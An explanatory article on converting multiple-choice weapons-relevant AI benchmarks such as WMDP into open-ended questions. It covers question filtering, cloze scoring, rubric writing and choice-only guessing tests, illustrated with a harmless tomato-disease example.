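# Turning multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant knowledge into open-ended questions

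## What a multiple-choice hazard question measures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, some of it relevant to weapons. Before releasing a new model, a developer will usually test whether it has knowledge that would help someone make a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Much of this testing uses written exams, often multiple-choice. A *hazard item* is a single question from such an exam, meant to show whether a model has knowledge relevant to making or using weapons.

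Some researchers want to remove the answer options from these questions and have the model answer in its own words. A model can choose a correct answer that it could not have produced itself, so the two versions of a question can lead to quite different conclusions about the same model.

### Why developers and governments set these exams

People fear that a model will help an attacker as it already helps a student or a lab technician, by explaining things, filling gaps and working out why something failed. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, distinguishes the risk that people of low or moderate skill gain access to medium-impact chemical or biological weapons from the risk that highly skilled people gain access to high-impact biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could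 support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

Governments now test models too. In May 2026 the US standards agency NIST said its tests of unreleased models would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (*US to evaluate upcoming models*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed agreements with the NIST centre responsible for these tests (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). Britain's AI Security Institute writes its own question sets.

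Testers can't directly check whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The closest lawful substitute is a human uplift study, in which one group works on a harmless but comparable task with a model's help and another group has only the internet. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink call this the gold standard. Their employer, the AI Security Institute, has run several such studies, which can take weeks, and found them too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. A question set takes expert work to create once, then costs little to run again. This largely explains why labs rely so much on closed questions with automatic grading. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, such questions made up around 40% of the biorisk evaluations that Anthropic described in public, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

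Besides cost, another reason for using substitutes is that an exam asking for the dangerous details would have to contain them, which would reveal them to anyone who obtained the exam. Writers of hazard questions therefore tend to ask about closely related knowledge instead.

### The WMDP benchmark

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known public exam of this kind, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring them. Of WMDP's 3,668 four-option questions, 1,987 cover cybersecurity, 1,273 cover biology and 408 cover chemistry. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

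Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to pass through, and wrote questions the attacker might encounter along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The name includes "proxy" because the writers looked for knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the hazardous knowledge. They left out what they judged too sensitive to publish.

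Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. To check whether the public biology questions were a good proxy for these, they tested a small model, Zephyr-7B, on both sets. The model scored similarly on the two sets, both before and after the team altered it to remove hazardous knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the withheld ones, though it comes from a single small model. It can't show that either set tracks what a model would tell a person who asked for help, because both sets are multiple-choice.

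The model receives a question and four options, and a program reads the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as its next output. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and random guessing scores 25% on average. In 2024, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 82.2% on biology, 64.7% on chemistry and 55.3% on cybersecurity. The benchmark is still in use. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-to-run version updated in February 2026, has the model write out its chosen letter instead, and also reports the percentage correct.

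WMDP was also meant to test "unlearning", the removal of selected knowledge from a model after training. The team's own unlearning method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above guessing, while the model's score on a general-knowledge exam fell by only one point. So people use WMDP scores to judge both whether a model has hazardous knowledge and whether unlearning has removed it.

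A low score supports a firmer conclusion than a high score. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, whereas a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right sequence. The multiple-choice format adds to this difference because the correct answer is in view. If a model really tries and still fails, that is strong evidence of ignorance, while success is weaker evidence of knowledge.

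This mattered less when models scored poorly. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks of this sort are no longer informative about what newer models can do. Reassuringly low scores are now rare, and most of the debate is about what high scores mean.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

A harmless question shows the problem as well as a dangerous one would. Suppose the exam is about gardening:

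*Tomatoes on a plant develop dark, sunken patches at the blossom end, the end opposite the stalk. What is the cause?*

- A. A virus that aphids spread
- B. Too little calcium reaching the fruit
- C. Sunburn
- D. Frost damage to the flowers

The correct answer is B. Gardeners call this condition blossom-end rot. The question text without its options is called the *stem*, and the three wrong options are called *distractors*.

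A person *recognises* an answer by picking it out from a set of options, and *produces* one by giving it with only the stem to go on. Someone who has never grown a tomato but vaguely remembers that calcium is involved would pick B from the four options, but might well blame a fungus if asked the question without them. An experienced grower would answer correctly either way. On the four-option version, both get the same mark, as does a third person who knows nothing about tomatoes and works out the answer from the way the options look.

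Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, put the distinction formally. Call the question Q and the model F. Given the question alone, the model returns a response R:

R = F(Q)

Let A be the set of all correct answers to Q. Grading an open question means deciding whether R belongs to A. For the tomato question, A contains "too little calcium reaching the fruit", "the tomatoes are short of calcium" and any number of other wordings. Free answers are awkward to grade because nobody can list every member of A.

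A multiple-choice item takes one member of A, call it *a*, and sets it beside some wrong answers w₁, w₂, … wₙ that lie outside A. The tomato item has three of them. The model now receives more than the question:

R = F(Q, {a, w₁, … wₙ})

and its response is correct only if R = *a*. Two things have changed at once. The grader no longer has to deal with the whole of A, because a single answer counts, and a simple program can check for it. That is the change the test-makers wanted. But the input has changed as well. The model now has the right answer in hand and needs only to tell it apart from the wrong ones, which is what Chandak and colleagues call a discriminative task, as opposed to a generative one.

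They also compare the difficulty of these tasks using an intermediate one, *verification*, which means judging a single proposed answer on its own. Telling options apart is easier than verification. A perfect verifier could pass any multiple-choice exam by checking each option in turn and choosing the correct one. But someone who is good only at choosing between options relies on a guarantee that one of them is right, and will pick something even when all four are wrong.

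Where producing an answer falls in this ranking depends on how many correct answers the question has. If there is only one, producing it is at least as hard as verifying it, since anyone who can produce it can compare it with the proposed answer. Producing an answer can be easier than verifying one when many are correct, because any of them will do. Options therefore seem to help most on questions with one specific answer, which include many factual exam questions.

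### How much each format gives away

Multiple-choice and open questions are the two ends of a range. The tomato question can sit anywhere along it.

Offering more than four options makes the answer somewhat harder to guess. MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge exam, has ten options per question, which lowers the success rate of blind guessing from 25% to 10%. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, by a RAND team (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), uses 61 questions about which piece of biological software suits a given task, each with the same list of 53 programs. A blind guess succeeds about once in fifty tries, or more often on questions where several programs were acceptable. A model given this list still knows that the answer is on it. The team also asked all 61 questions without a list.

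A *multiple-response item* removes some of that help. It presents several statements, and the model scores only if it selects exactly the true ones. For the tomatoes, the statements might be that the fruit is short of calcium, that uneven watering makes the problem more likely, that a soil fungus causes it, that aphids spread it, and that frost brings it on. Only the first two are true. Five statements allow 31 possible selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, and the model can't just pick the best option. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes converting ordinary exam questions in a harmless field to this form and removing options such as "C and D are correct".

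Multiple-choice questions are common in current hazard testing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, uses them in its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory work. In April 2026 it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any of the human experts who had taken the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the same test and on two others modelled after it, and models answered all three in letters. Letter answers can still be scored incorrectly. The testing software showed models a template containing a dollar sign, some models copied the sign into their answers, and the software then treated clear selections as missing. Meta's testers also encountered badly formatted multiple-choice answers, and used another language model to extract the letters before scoring.

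*Cloze scoring* hides the options from the model. The tester shows only the stem, measures the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. The usual WMDP method also compares probabilities, but it shows the model all four options and compares the probabilities of their letters. Cloze scores still depend on the tester's list of options. A model is marked correct if it gives the calcium answer a higher probability than the virus, the sunburn and the frost, even if it would have written something else when answering freely. Chandak and colleagues also point out that current models owe part of their ability to reasoning in writing before they answer, and cloze scoring doesn't let them do this.

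In the short free-answer format, neither the model nor the grader gets a list. The model reads the stem and writes a phrase or a few sentences, and a grader compares its answer with a *reference answer*, the correct answer on file. WMDP can be used this way. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a study of methods for controlling dual-use knowledge in models, asks models the biology questions both with their four options and as open questions, allowing up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a free answer.

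The most open-ended format is the long free answer, which a grader marks against a *rubric*, written guidance on what an answer must and must not contain. A rubric for the tomato question might require the answer to say that too little calcium reaches the fruit, and fail any answer that blames a fungus. SecureBio's World Class Bio is a 96-question test of this type on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, reports that the AI Security Institute's open questions typically draw answers of 100 to 400 words. The institute's long-form tasks require a complete laboratory plan, which would take an expert several hours to write. Pencharz and colleagues expect a good plan to run to more than 3,000 tokens. Tasks this long measure planning as well as knowledge, so a model can score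 low even if it knows the facts.

The dispute is about where on this range a hazard question should sit. Those who would remove the options argue that an attacker asks a model a question without giving it a list of answers, so only an answer the model produces itself is evidence of the danger. Their critics either defend options because they are cheap to grade and can be graded consistently, or think practical tasks matter more than questions in any format. They also disagree about how much of the drop in scores is real when the options are removed, whether free answers can be graded reliably, and how risky it is to write down the open questions and their answers.

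## How a question is converted, step by step

The quickest way to convert a multiple-choice question is to delete the options, ask the model for a short answer, and compare that answer with the correct option. Teachers call these "constructed response" questions. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends making them from existing multiple-choice questions instead of writing new ones. It also names two obstacles: finding questions that can be answered without their options, and scoring the answers.

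Deleting the options from the tomato question leaves only the stem, which describes the dark, sunken patches and asks for their cause. The reference answer is "too little calcium reaching the fruit". Suppose a model answers "irregular watering". Most experienced growers would accept that, because calcium travels to the fruit in water, and a plant that keeps drying out can't move it fast enough, even though the soil usually holds enough. A gardener who acted on the answer would probably get sound tomatoes. But "irregular watering" doesn't mean the same as the reference answer, so a grader who compares the two will mark a good answer wrong. The four-option version didn't have this problem, because watering wasn't an option. Deleting the options also removed the reader's clues about what kind of cause the examiner had in mind.

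In a hazard exam, a mistake like this understates what a model knows, which is worse than overstating it. Much of the conversion work goes into preventing such mistakes.

### Which stems can stand alone

Some stems cannot be answered without their options. In "Which of these would harm a tomato plant most?", "these" refers to the options. The same problem arises when the correct option is "both A and C".

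For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had to remove questions that depend on their answer options from WMDP's biology set. They had trained models on text stripped of material related to biological threats, and wanted to measure what the models knew without showing them any options. They had o3, an OpenAI model, sort the questions. They instructed it to classify a question as dependent on its options if the question mentions them, calls for a selection from the list, or would be incomplete without the list, or if the options mention each other or merely finish the stem's sentence. A question can stand alone if it makes sense by itself and a knowledgeable person could answer it correctly without seeing any options. o3 rejected 197 of the 1,273 questions.

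Other filters use similar criteria. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), a study of exam questions as training material for models, rejects stems containing "EXCEPT" or "which of the following". It also rejects stems that ask what "best describes" something, because answering them requires comparing the options. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reports using GPT-5.2 to sort 4,958 medical questions into "yes", "no" and "maybe". Its criteria for removal include naming a body part without asking anything about it.

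Phrases are a crude guide, though. "Which of the following nutrients is a tomato with blossom-end rot short of?" contains a forbidden phrase, but anyone who knows the subject can answer it without seeing the options. To measure how often such mistakes happen, Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024), in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, had a language model accept or reject each of 41,955 questions from nine general exams, then checked 100 acceptances and 100 rejections by hand. About 5% of the acceptances were mistakes, compared with about 40% of the rejections. The mistaken rejections were often due to "which of" wording. So they added a second round, in which the model rated from 1 to 10 how confidently someone could answer without the options, and they restored rejected questions that scored at least 5.

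Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, started from the same collection but had the opposite complaint, that too many unsuitable questions had got through. They dropped every stem that contained a phrase pointing to the options or didn't end in a full stop or a question mark, accepting that they probably lost some good questions this way. In some questions, each option gave a verdict with a reason ("state law, because…"). The stems of these questions were clear enough, but the grading program couldn't judge a freely written reason, so they used those questions only in formats that showed the options.

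A tester can often turn an item that fails the filter into a multiple-response item, as *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* does.

Chandak and colleagues planned to compare each free answer with a single reference answer, so they needed more than a stem that made sense. For MMLU-Pro, they first had a model, DeepSeek-V3, rate the questions from 1 to 10, and kept those rated 8 or higher. Two of the researchers then rated a sample by hand, giving each question one score from 1 to 5 for whether it was specific enough to answer without options and another for whether it had only one correct answer, differences of wording aside. A question needed at least a 4 on both. They checked GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, only by hand, spending about five minutes on each question.

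| Who screened | Questions | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | WMDP biology | o3 judges whether the stem can stand alone | 1,273 | 1,076 (85%) |
| Myrzakhan and colleagues | Nine general exams | A model says yes or no, then rates the rejects | 41,955 | 23,839 (57%) |
| Raman and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | Search for phrases and stem endings | 12,032 | 7,130 (59%) |
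| Chandak and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek-V3 rating of 8 or more | about 12,000 | 5,500 (46%) |
| Chandak and colleagues | Sample of those 5,500 | Two people: specific, with one correct answer | 800 | 493 (62%) |
| Chandak and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond | Two people: specific, with one correct answer | 198 | 126 (64%) |

If the hand check had removed the same share of all 5,500 questions, a little over a quarter of MMLU-Pro would have passed both screens. This estimate is rough because Chandak and colleagues balanced their sample by subject.

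O'Brien and colleagues kept far more, but their test was easier to pass because o3 had to decide only whether an expert could give a correct answer, not whether there was only one. The tomato question passes that test and the phrase filters, but it fails the requirement of a single correct answer because of the watering. Preparing WMDP's biology questions for free answers, with one reference answer each, would therefore probably eliminate many more than 197 of them.

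### How filtering changes the exam

The questions that survive aren't a representative sample of the original exam. In MMLU-Pro, engineering, mathematics, physics and chemistry questions often have numerical answers, and such questions rarely need the options to be clear. Chandak and colleagues found that their model filter favoured these subjects. They drew the sample of 800 to restore the balance, but the hand check skewed it again by removing a large share of the law, psychology and history questions.

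These filters don't measure how hard a question is, but they can still change the mix of difficulty. Myrzakhan and colleagues screened nine exams and kept 91% of the questions in ARC, which covers school science, 55% in MMLU, a broad academic exam, and 39% in HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. As a result, ARC's share of the collection rose from 8% to 13%, while HellaSwag's fell from 24% to 16%.

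Within a single exam, the filters are also most likely to remove questions that ask which option is worst, best or most likely, which require weighing alternatives against each other. Questions about a single named fact nearly always stay. This weakens a hazard exam, because someone planning an attack would have to choose between imperfect courses of action, and a model that helps with such choices may be more useful to them than one that recites facts. To keep these questions, a tester has to rewrite them, for instance by moving the alternatives into the stem, which brings back some of the help that the options gave.

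A score on the surviving open-ended items is therefore not comparable with an old score on the full multiple-choice exam. A comparison requires running the same items in both formats, as Lee and colleagues did with every question.

### Cloze scoring, which needs no further writing

A tester can stop after the filter and use cloze scoring, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their 1,076 questions. Their models had not been separately trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and cloze scoring doesn't require such training.

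For the tomato question, the procedure starts with four separate runs of the model. Each run contains the stem followed by one option, as if that option were the answer: first the virus, then the calcium, then the sunburn, then the frost. The model writes nothing. The testing program reads off the probability of each token in the option, given the text before it. If the option consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ, its score in the simplest version is

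score = (1/n) × [log P(t₁ | stem) + log P(t₂ | stem, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | stem, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

Dividing by n keeps long answers from losing almost automatically. Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives every word of "Too little calcium reaching the fruit" a probability of 0.5 and the single word "Sunburn" a probability of 0.05. The whole calcium phrase then has a probability of 0.5⁶, or about 0.016, so "Sunburn" would score higher even though the model gave each word of the calcium answer ten times the probability. In natural logarithms, the calcium answer totals −4.16 and "Sunburn" −3.00. Dividing by length changes these to −0.69 and −3.00, so the calcium answer scores higher.

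The model can't compare the options, because no run contains more than one. It can't rule out frost by judging calcium the better answer, or notice that one option is longer than the rest. The testing program compares the options afterwards.

Cloze scoring also avoids the watering problem, as multiple choice does, because watering isn't one of the options and so is never marked right or wrong. The score depends on the exact wording of the options. A model might assign a much higher probability to "calcium deficiency" than to "too little calcium reaching the fruit", but only the wording used in the option is scored.

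### Rewriting the stem

To get an answer in the model's own words, the tester has to add to the stem any information the options conveyed. For example, in their multiple-choice prompt, Lee and colleagues asked for the number of the most useful program on a list. In the open-ended version, they asked for only one answer and specified that it must name specific software that a user can download or buy. The list of programs had made these requirements obvious.

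Some questions need fewer changes because their stems are detailed and the answer options add less information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results on 108 such questions, which the company converted from multiple-choice to short-answer. They come from ProtocolQA, a set by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question describes a common laboratory procedure containing a serious error, gives the result, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI calls the short-answer version harder and more realistic.

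The tomato stem has to make clear what kind of cause it is asking for. One repair would be:

*What goes wrong inside the fruit to produce these patches, and what growing condition commonly brings it about? Give one answer to each part.*

If a model knows only about the watering, it can now say so in the right place, and the missing half of its answer is a real omission. The last sentence follows Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's advice that the question must ask for two items if the grading guidance requires two out of a possible five. Otherwise a model that gives one good answer and stops will lose marks under a rule it never saw.

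They advise that a question should not only be clear but also bear on a definite risk, so that the tester can say what it would mean if a model always got it right. It should be hard to answer from a quick web search or from memory of a published text. It should also sound like the person who would really ask it, including any misconceptions that person would have. They often see writers use an exam-like style instead.

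Taken seriously, that last piece of advice changes the tomato question a good deal. A worried gardener might write:

*The bottoms of my tomatoes are going black. I've sprayed twice for blight and it hasn't helped. What should I do differently?*

The best answer is now to water evenly, and calcium has become the explanation for it. This may well be a better test of whether a model can help a gardener. But both the question and the answer have changed, so testers could no longer tell from a change in score what effect removing the options had. To measure the effect of the format, they have to keep the content the same, as Raman and colleagues did.

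One weakness of a light conversion is that a model may still answer from memory. WMDP has been public since March 2024, and a model trained on a question and its answer may recall the answer with or without the answer choices.

### Writing the answer key

The simplest answer key is the original correct option, used as a reference answer. Someone still has to decide how much an answer may differ from it. Myrzakhan and colleagues instructed their grading model to accept extra information as long as nothing in the answer conflicted with the reference. Chandak and colleagues told their human graders to be strict when an answer was less specific than the reference, and to allow errors of up to 1% in numerical answers.

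For questions with more than one good answer, Chandak and colleagues suggest either a more specific stem or a list of reference answers. A list would let the original tomato stem stand, with both calcium and irregular watering as reference answers. That keeps the question natural and doesn't hint at the answer, but it works only if the writer thinks of every good answer in advance. Lee and colleagues accepted a program that wasn't in their key if it was suitable and specific enough for the task, with biologists on the team checking the literature, and they marked overly general answers wrong. This is practical for 61 questions but would be a large job for several thousand.

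A rubric can do more than a list, because it can also say what earns part of the marks and what forfeits them. For the repaired tomato question, a short one might read:

- **Correct:** says that the fruit is short of calcium, and names uneven watering or dry soil as the condition.
- **Partly correct:** makes only one of these two points.
- **Incorrect:** makes neither point, or blames a fungus, a virus or an insect, whatever else it says.
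- **No answer:** declines to answer.

"Calcium can't get to the fruit because the soil keeps drying out" is correct. "Irregular watering" is partly correct, because the stem now asks for two things and this answer gives only one. "A nutrient problem" is too vague to earn any credit. "A fungus, which low calcium makes worse" is incorrect even though it mentions calcium, because a gardener who believed it would use a fungicide.

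The rule about fungus is the disqualifying part of the rubric. *PReMind* (2026), a study of AI advice about hazards in the home, uses a similar rule. Each reference states the expected advice and its acceptable alternatives, but a harmful instruction outweighs any good advice around it. In a hazard exam, such a rule denies credit to an answer that contains the right term but would still lead its reader to fail, and to one that lists every cause the model can think of. The rubric has to specify that only blaming a fungus for the patches is disqualifying. Otherwise, a careless grader would fail an answer that accurately explains the calcium and adds that a fungus may invade the damaged patch later.

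The four grades in the tomato rubric follow Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's published grading template. The two researchers favour partial credit because it lets scores rise gradually as models improve, so testers can see when a model is getting close to a correct answer. Refusals get their own grade because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also find it useful to report the share of questions answered correctly, both out of all questions and out of those the model attempted.

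Their template also tells the grading model to treat the guidance as exhaustive and use no outside knowledge, but to accept synonyms and equivalent descriptions. This makes grading more predictable, but the rubric writer has to think of every good answer, because the grader can't accept one that was left out. Guidance that includes more than the question asks for can also cause grading errors. For example, if a question asks only for the name of the British prime minister and the guidance also mentions the date of the election, an automatic grader may mark down an answer that gives only the name. For the same reason, the tomato rubric shouldn't explain that calcium travels in water.

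Rubrics can be much longer than this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for a science question, based on the question and an ideal answer. Each criterion must be self-contained, so that a non-expert grader can apply it without looking anything up, and is labeled to show whether it is essential or merely important. Twenty criteria would suit a full laboratory plan, but they would mostly reward padding in an answer that needs only one fact about tomatoes.

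### Trying the question out

Question writers rarely foresee all the answers they will get. At the AI Security Institute, people or AI systems answer the draft questions, and the team then reviews and refines the questions and grading guidance together. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that this usually takes two or three rounds. An answer that is hard to grade is a sign that the guidance needs work.

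A trial of the tomato question would soon produce this answer: "The tissue at the end of the fruit breaks down, usually because of irregular watering." The first half correctly describes what goes wrong inside the fruit, which is what the stem asked. But the rubric requires calcium, so the answer unfairly gets only partial credit. Another answer might mention calcium and then give root damage from hoeing as the cause, which is valid but not listed in the rubric.

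The second problem is easy to fix by adding damaged roots to the accepted conditions. The first requires another change to the stem:

*Which substance is the fruit short of, and what growing condition commonly causes the shortage? Name one of each.*

The first part now has only one good answer, but the new stem hints at it by revealing that the patches come from a shortage. That rules out the virus, the sunburn and the frost, and a model with no knowledge of tomatoes could guess among the few nutrients that gardeners talk about. The second part partly makes up for this. A writer who thinks the hint gives away too much can return to the original stem and accept both calcium and watering. There may be no natural wording of this question that gives nothing away and has exactly one answer.

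OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a similar revision process for real hazard questions. OpenAI wrote long-form questions on biological threats with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens, and gave each question a detailed rubric. It compared the grading model's marks with a biosecurity expert's, then adjusted the rubric and the grader based on the expert's comments. These questions were open-ended from the start, but converted questions need the same checks and adjustments.

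When an exam has hundreds of questions, nobody can study every answer, but the pattern of results can show which questions to review. *BioEVAL* (2026) describes using results this way for a multiple-choice exam in bioengineering. After 21 models had answered 380 questions, the team had experts review the questions that almost every model got wrong and those that every model got right. A question that nearly all models get wrong may be hard, but it may also be ambiguous, have a second defensible answer, or have a mistake in the key. The experts removed two questions and sent 19 back for revision.

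The check also works well for open-ended items, which more often have a second defensible answer. If nineteen models out of twenty answered "irregular watering" to the original tomato stem, the key would almost certainly be wrong. But people who know the subject have to make the decision, because a tester who deleted every question the models got wrong would also delete the hardest ones, and the exam would then overstate what the models know.

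## The case for removing the options

The argument for removing the options is that people who use chatbots don't supply them. A gardener with rotting tomatoes asks what is wrong without listing four possible causes and guaranteeing that one is right. Someone who wanted help with a weapon wouldn't provide such a list either. A test of what that person could get from a model should therefore give the model only what that person would give it.

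Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give two reasons why the AI Security Institute relies more on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. Open questions "mirror real-world use cases of AI systems in chat and dialogue applications", and multiple-choice questions let models reach the correct answer by ruling out the wrong ones. Suppose a model is asked what damaged a tomato crop, and it knows that sunburn marks the side of the fruit facing the sun, that frosted flowers drop off without fruiting, and that aphid-borne viruses show mainly in the leaves. It can rule out three options and choose calcium without knowing that calcium has anything to do with tomatoes. Its knowledge is real, but it could not have named the cause without the list.

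Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) make a similar case from ordinary biology in *LABBench2*. They count the multiple-choice answers in their earlier benchmark, LAB-Bench, among its "concessions to make grading easier", and its successor largely uses open answers. In one new set of questions, the model must explain why an expert panel excluded a particular study from a review. The team left these questions open so that the model has to find the flaw without a checklist. A list of possible flaws would show the model where to look, which is much of what a novice doesn't know.

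The realism argument has a gap, though, because people sometimes bring candidate answers with them. A gardener who has read three explanations online may paste in all three and ask which is right. A model that can only recognise the answer would be useful to that gardener, but less useful than its exam score suggests, because the right explanation may not be among the three.

OpenAI, which converted the ProtocolQA questions to short answers, still runs tests in both formats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the best of the new models scored 43.5% on the converted questions, below the 54% mark for a strong human expert. On 60 four-option questions about practical know-how, the best new model scored 84.1% with refusals counted as correct, above the experts' 80%. The best new model also beat the expert mark on a third set, of 156 short-answer troubleshooting questions, scoring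 48.0% against 36.4%, so format alone doesn't determine whether models beat experts. The three sets differ in content as well as format, so comparing them can't show how much the options contribute. Giving a model the options without the question would test that more directly.

### How much the options give away

In a *choice-only test*, the model sees the lettered options without the question and has to pick one. A model that scores well above chance must be getting its answers from the options or from having seen the exam before.

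O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option, which doesn't require a model, scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The tomato question has the same fault, since its correct answer, "Too little calcium reaching the fruit", is the longest of the four options. This is an easy mistake to make because the writer has to word the correct answer carefully enough to make it true, while a wrong answer only has to sound plausible.

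Language models do better than the length rule. O'Brien and colleagues gave three of them the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. The researchers included Llama 3.3 because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP became public. That model scored highest, so memorised exam questions are an unlikely explanation for the results.

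All three models chose the correct answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.81%. If each had guessed blindly and independently, all three would have been correct on about 20 questions. Even at their actual success rates, all three would have been correct on only about 180 if their answers had been independent. The models were evidently responding to the same features of the questions.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate *g*. Its score is then

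score = k + (1 − k) × g

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on these questions. The share it could answer without guessing depends on how accurate its guesses were on the rest. If it guessed at random (g = 0.25), that share was about 52%. If it picked the longest option (g = 0.46), the share was about 33%. If it guessed as accurately as Llama 3.3 did without the questions, the share was only about 20%. These estimates assume that the cues work equally well on the questions a model can't answer without guessing, which may be false.

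The evidence for WMDP's cybersecurity questions is much thinner. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, removed selected facts from a model, then retrained it on different facts from the same field to see whether the removed ones came back. Accuracy rose on 21 of the 28 questions they analysed. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 (52%) and in 1 of the other 7 (14%). A gap that wide in that direction would occur by chance about one time in eleven, so this is a hint at most. If Sondej and Yang's suspicion is right, though, part of what looks like recovered knowledge in such experiments is a recovered ability to guess.

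Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the questions. They then tested it on options from questions it hadn't trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where ten options put chance at 10%.

So the extra options made blind guessing much harder but practised guessing slightly easier. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added wrong answers, and Chandak and colleagues think model-written options make the problem worse. Their guesser scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a model had written every question and option. Having a model write more distractors for a hazard exam, though inexpensive, may therefore fail to repair it.

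Without the training, the same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model taking a hazard exam has normally had no practice at guessing the answers to that particular exam, unless its questions got into the training data. The 41% therefore measures how well a model can guess after being trained to do so, and an ordinary model may do much worse.

### Guessable questions and guessed answers

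None of this proves that a model guesses when it has the question in front of it. A student who could have worked out an answer from the wording may simply have known it. Chandak and colleagues concede the point, and WMDP's own history contains an example. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on the biology questions. It would have scored 46% by picking the longest option every time, so it was leaving an easy cue unused. (The unlearning may have damaged its ability to use cues along with its knowledge.)

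Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this more directly. They searched six sets of everyday-reasoning questions for pairs that could share two options but have different correct answers. For example, two gardening questions might share the options "too little calcium" and "a fungus", with one question about blossom-end rot and the other about white powder on the leaves. A model that ignores the questions can't score above 50% on such pairs, whatever cues it finds in the options.

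They collected 820 questions this way and compared twelve models' rankings on them with their rankings on the original exams. The rankings were nearly the same. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 or 0.91 depending on how many solved examples the models were shown first. About three or four of the 66 possible pairs of models therefore changed order. If some models had ranked high on the original exams because they could read the options, they should have dropped in the new ranking.

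This is good evidence against the claim that leading models are merely skilled test-takers, though it comes from 2024 models and questions unrelated to weapons. It is less reassuring for a hazard exam, where the score itself matters more than the ranking. OpenAI compares each score with a threshold. If the options raise every model's score by fifteen points, the ranking stays the same, but a model can still land on the wrong side of the threshold. Setting the threshold by giving human experts the same exam helps only to the extent that the options raise the experts' scores as much as the models'.

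Another objection is that choosing the right answer without seeing the question can itself require knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve models on the answer options alone and read 180 reasoning traces from three of them on school science questions. Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, discarded options that were false in themselves, or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly.

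For example, anyone who reads the tomato options "a virus that aphids spread", "too little calcium reaching the fruit", "sunburn" and "frost damage to the flowers" can tell that the question is about what has gone wrong with a fruit, and a good gardener might well guess the rest. A model's written trace may not accurately record how it reached its answer, but these traces passed several standard checks, and they make it hard to treat every point above chance as cheating.

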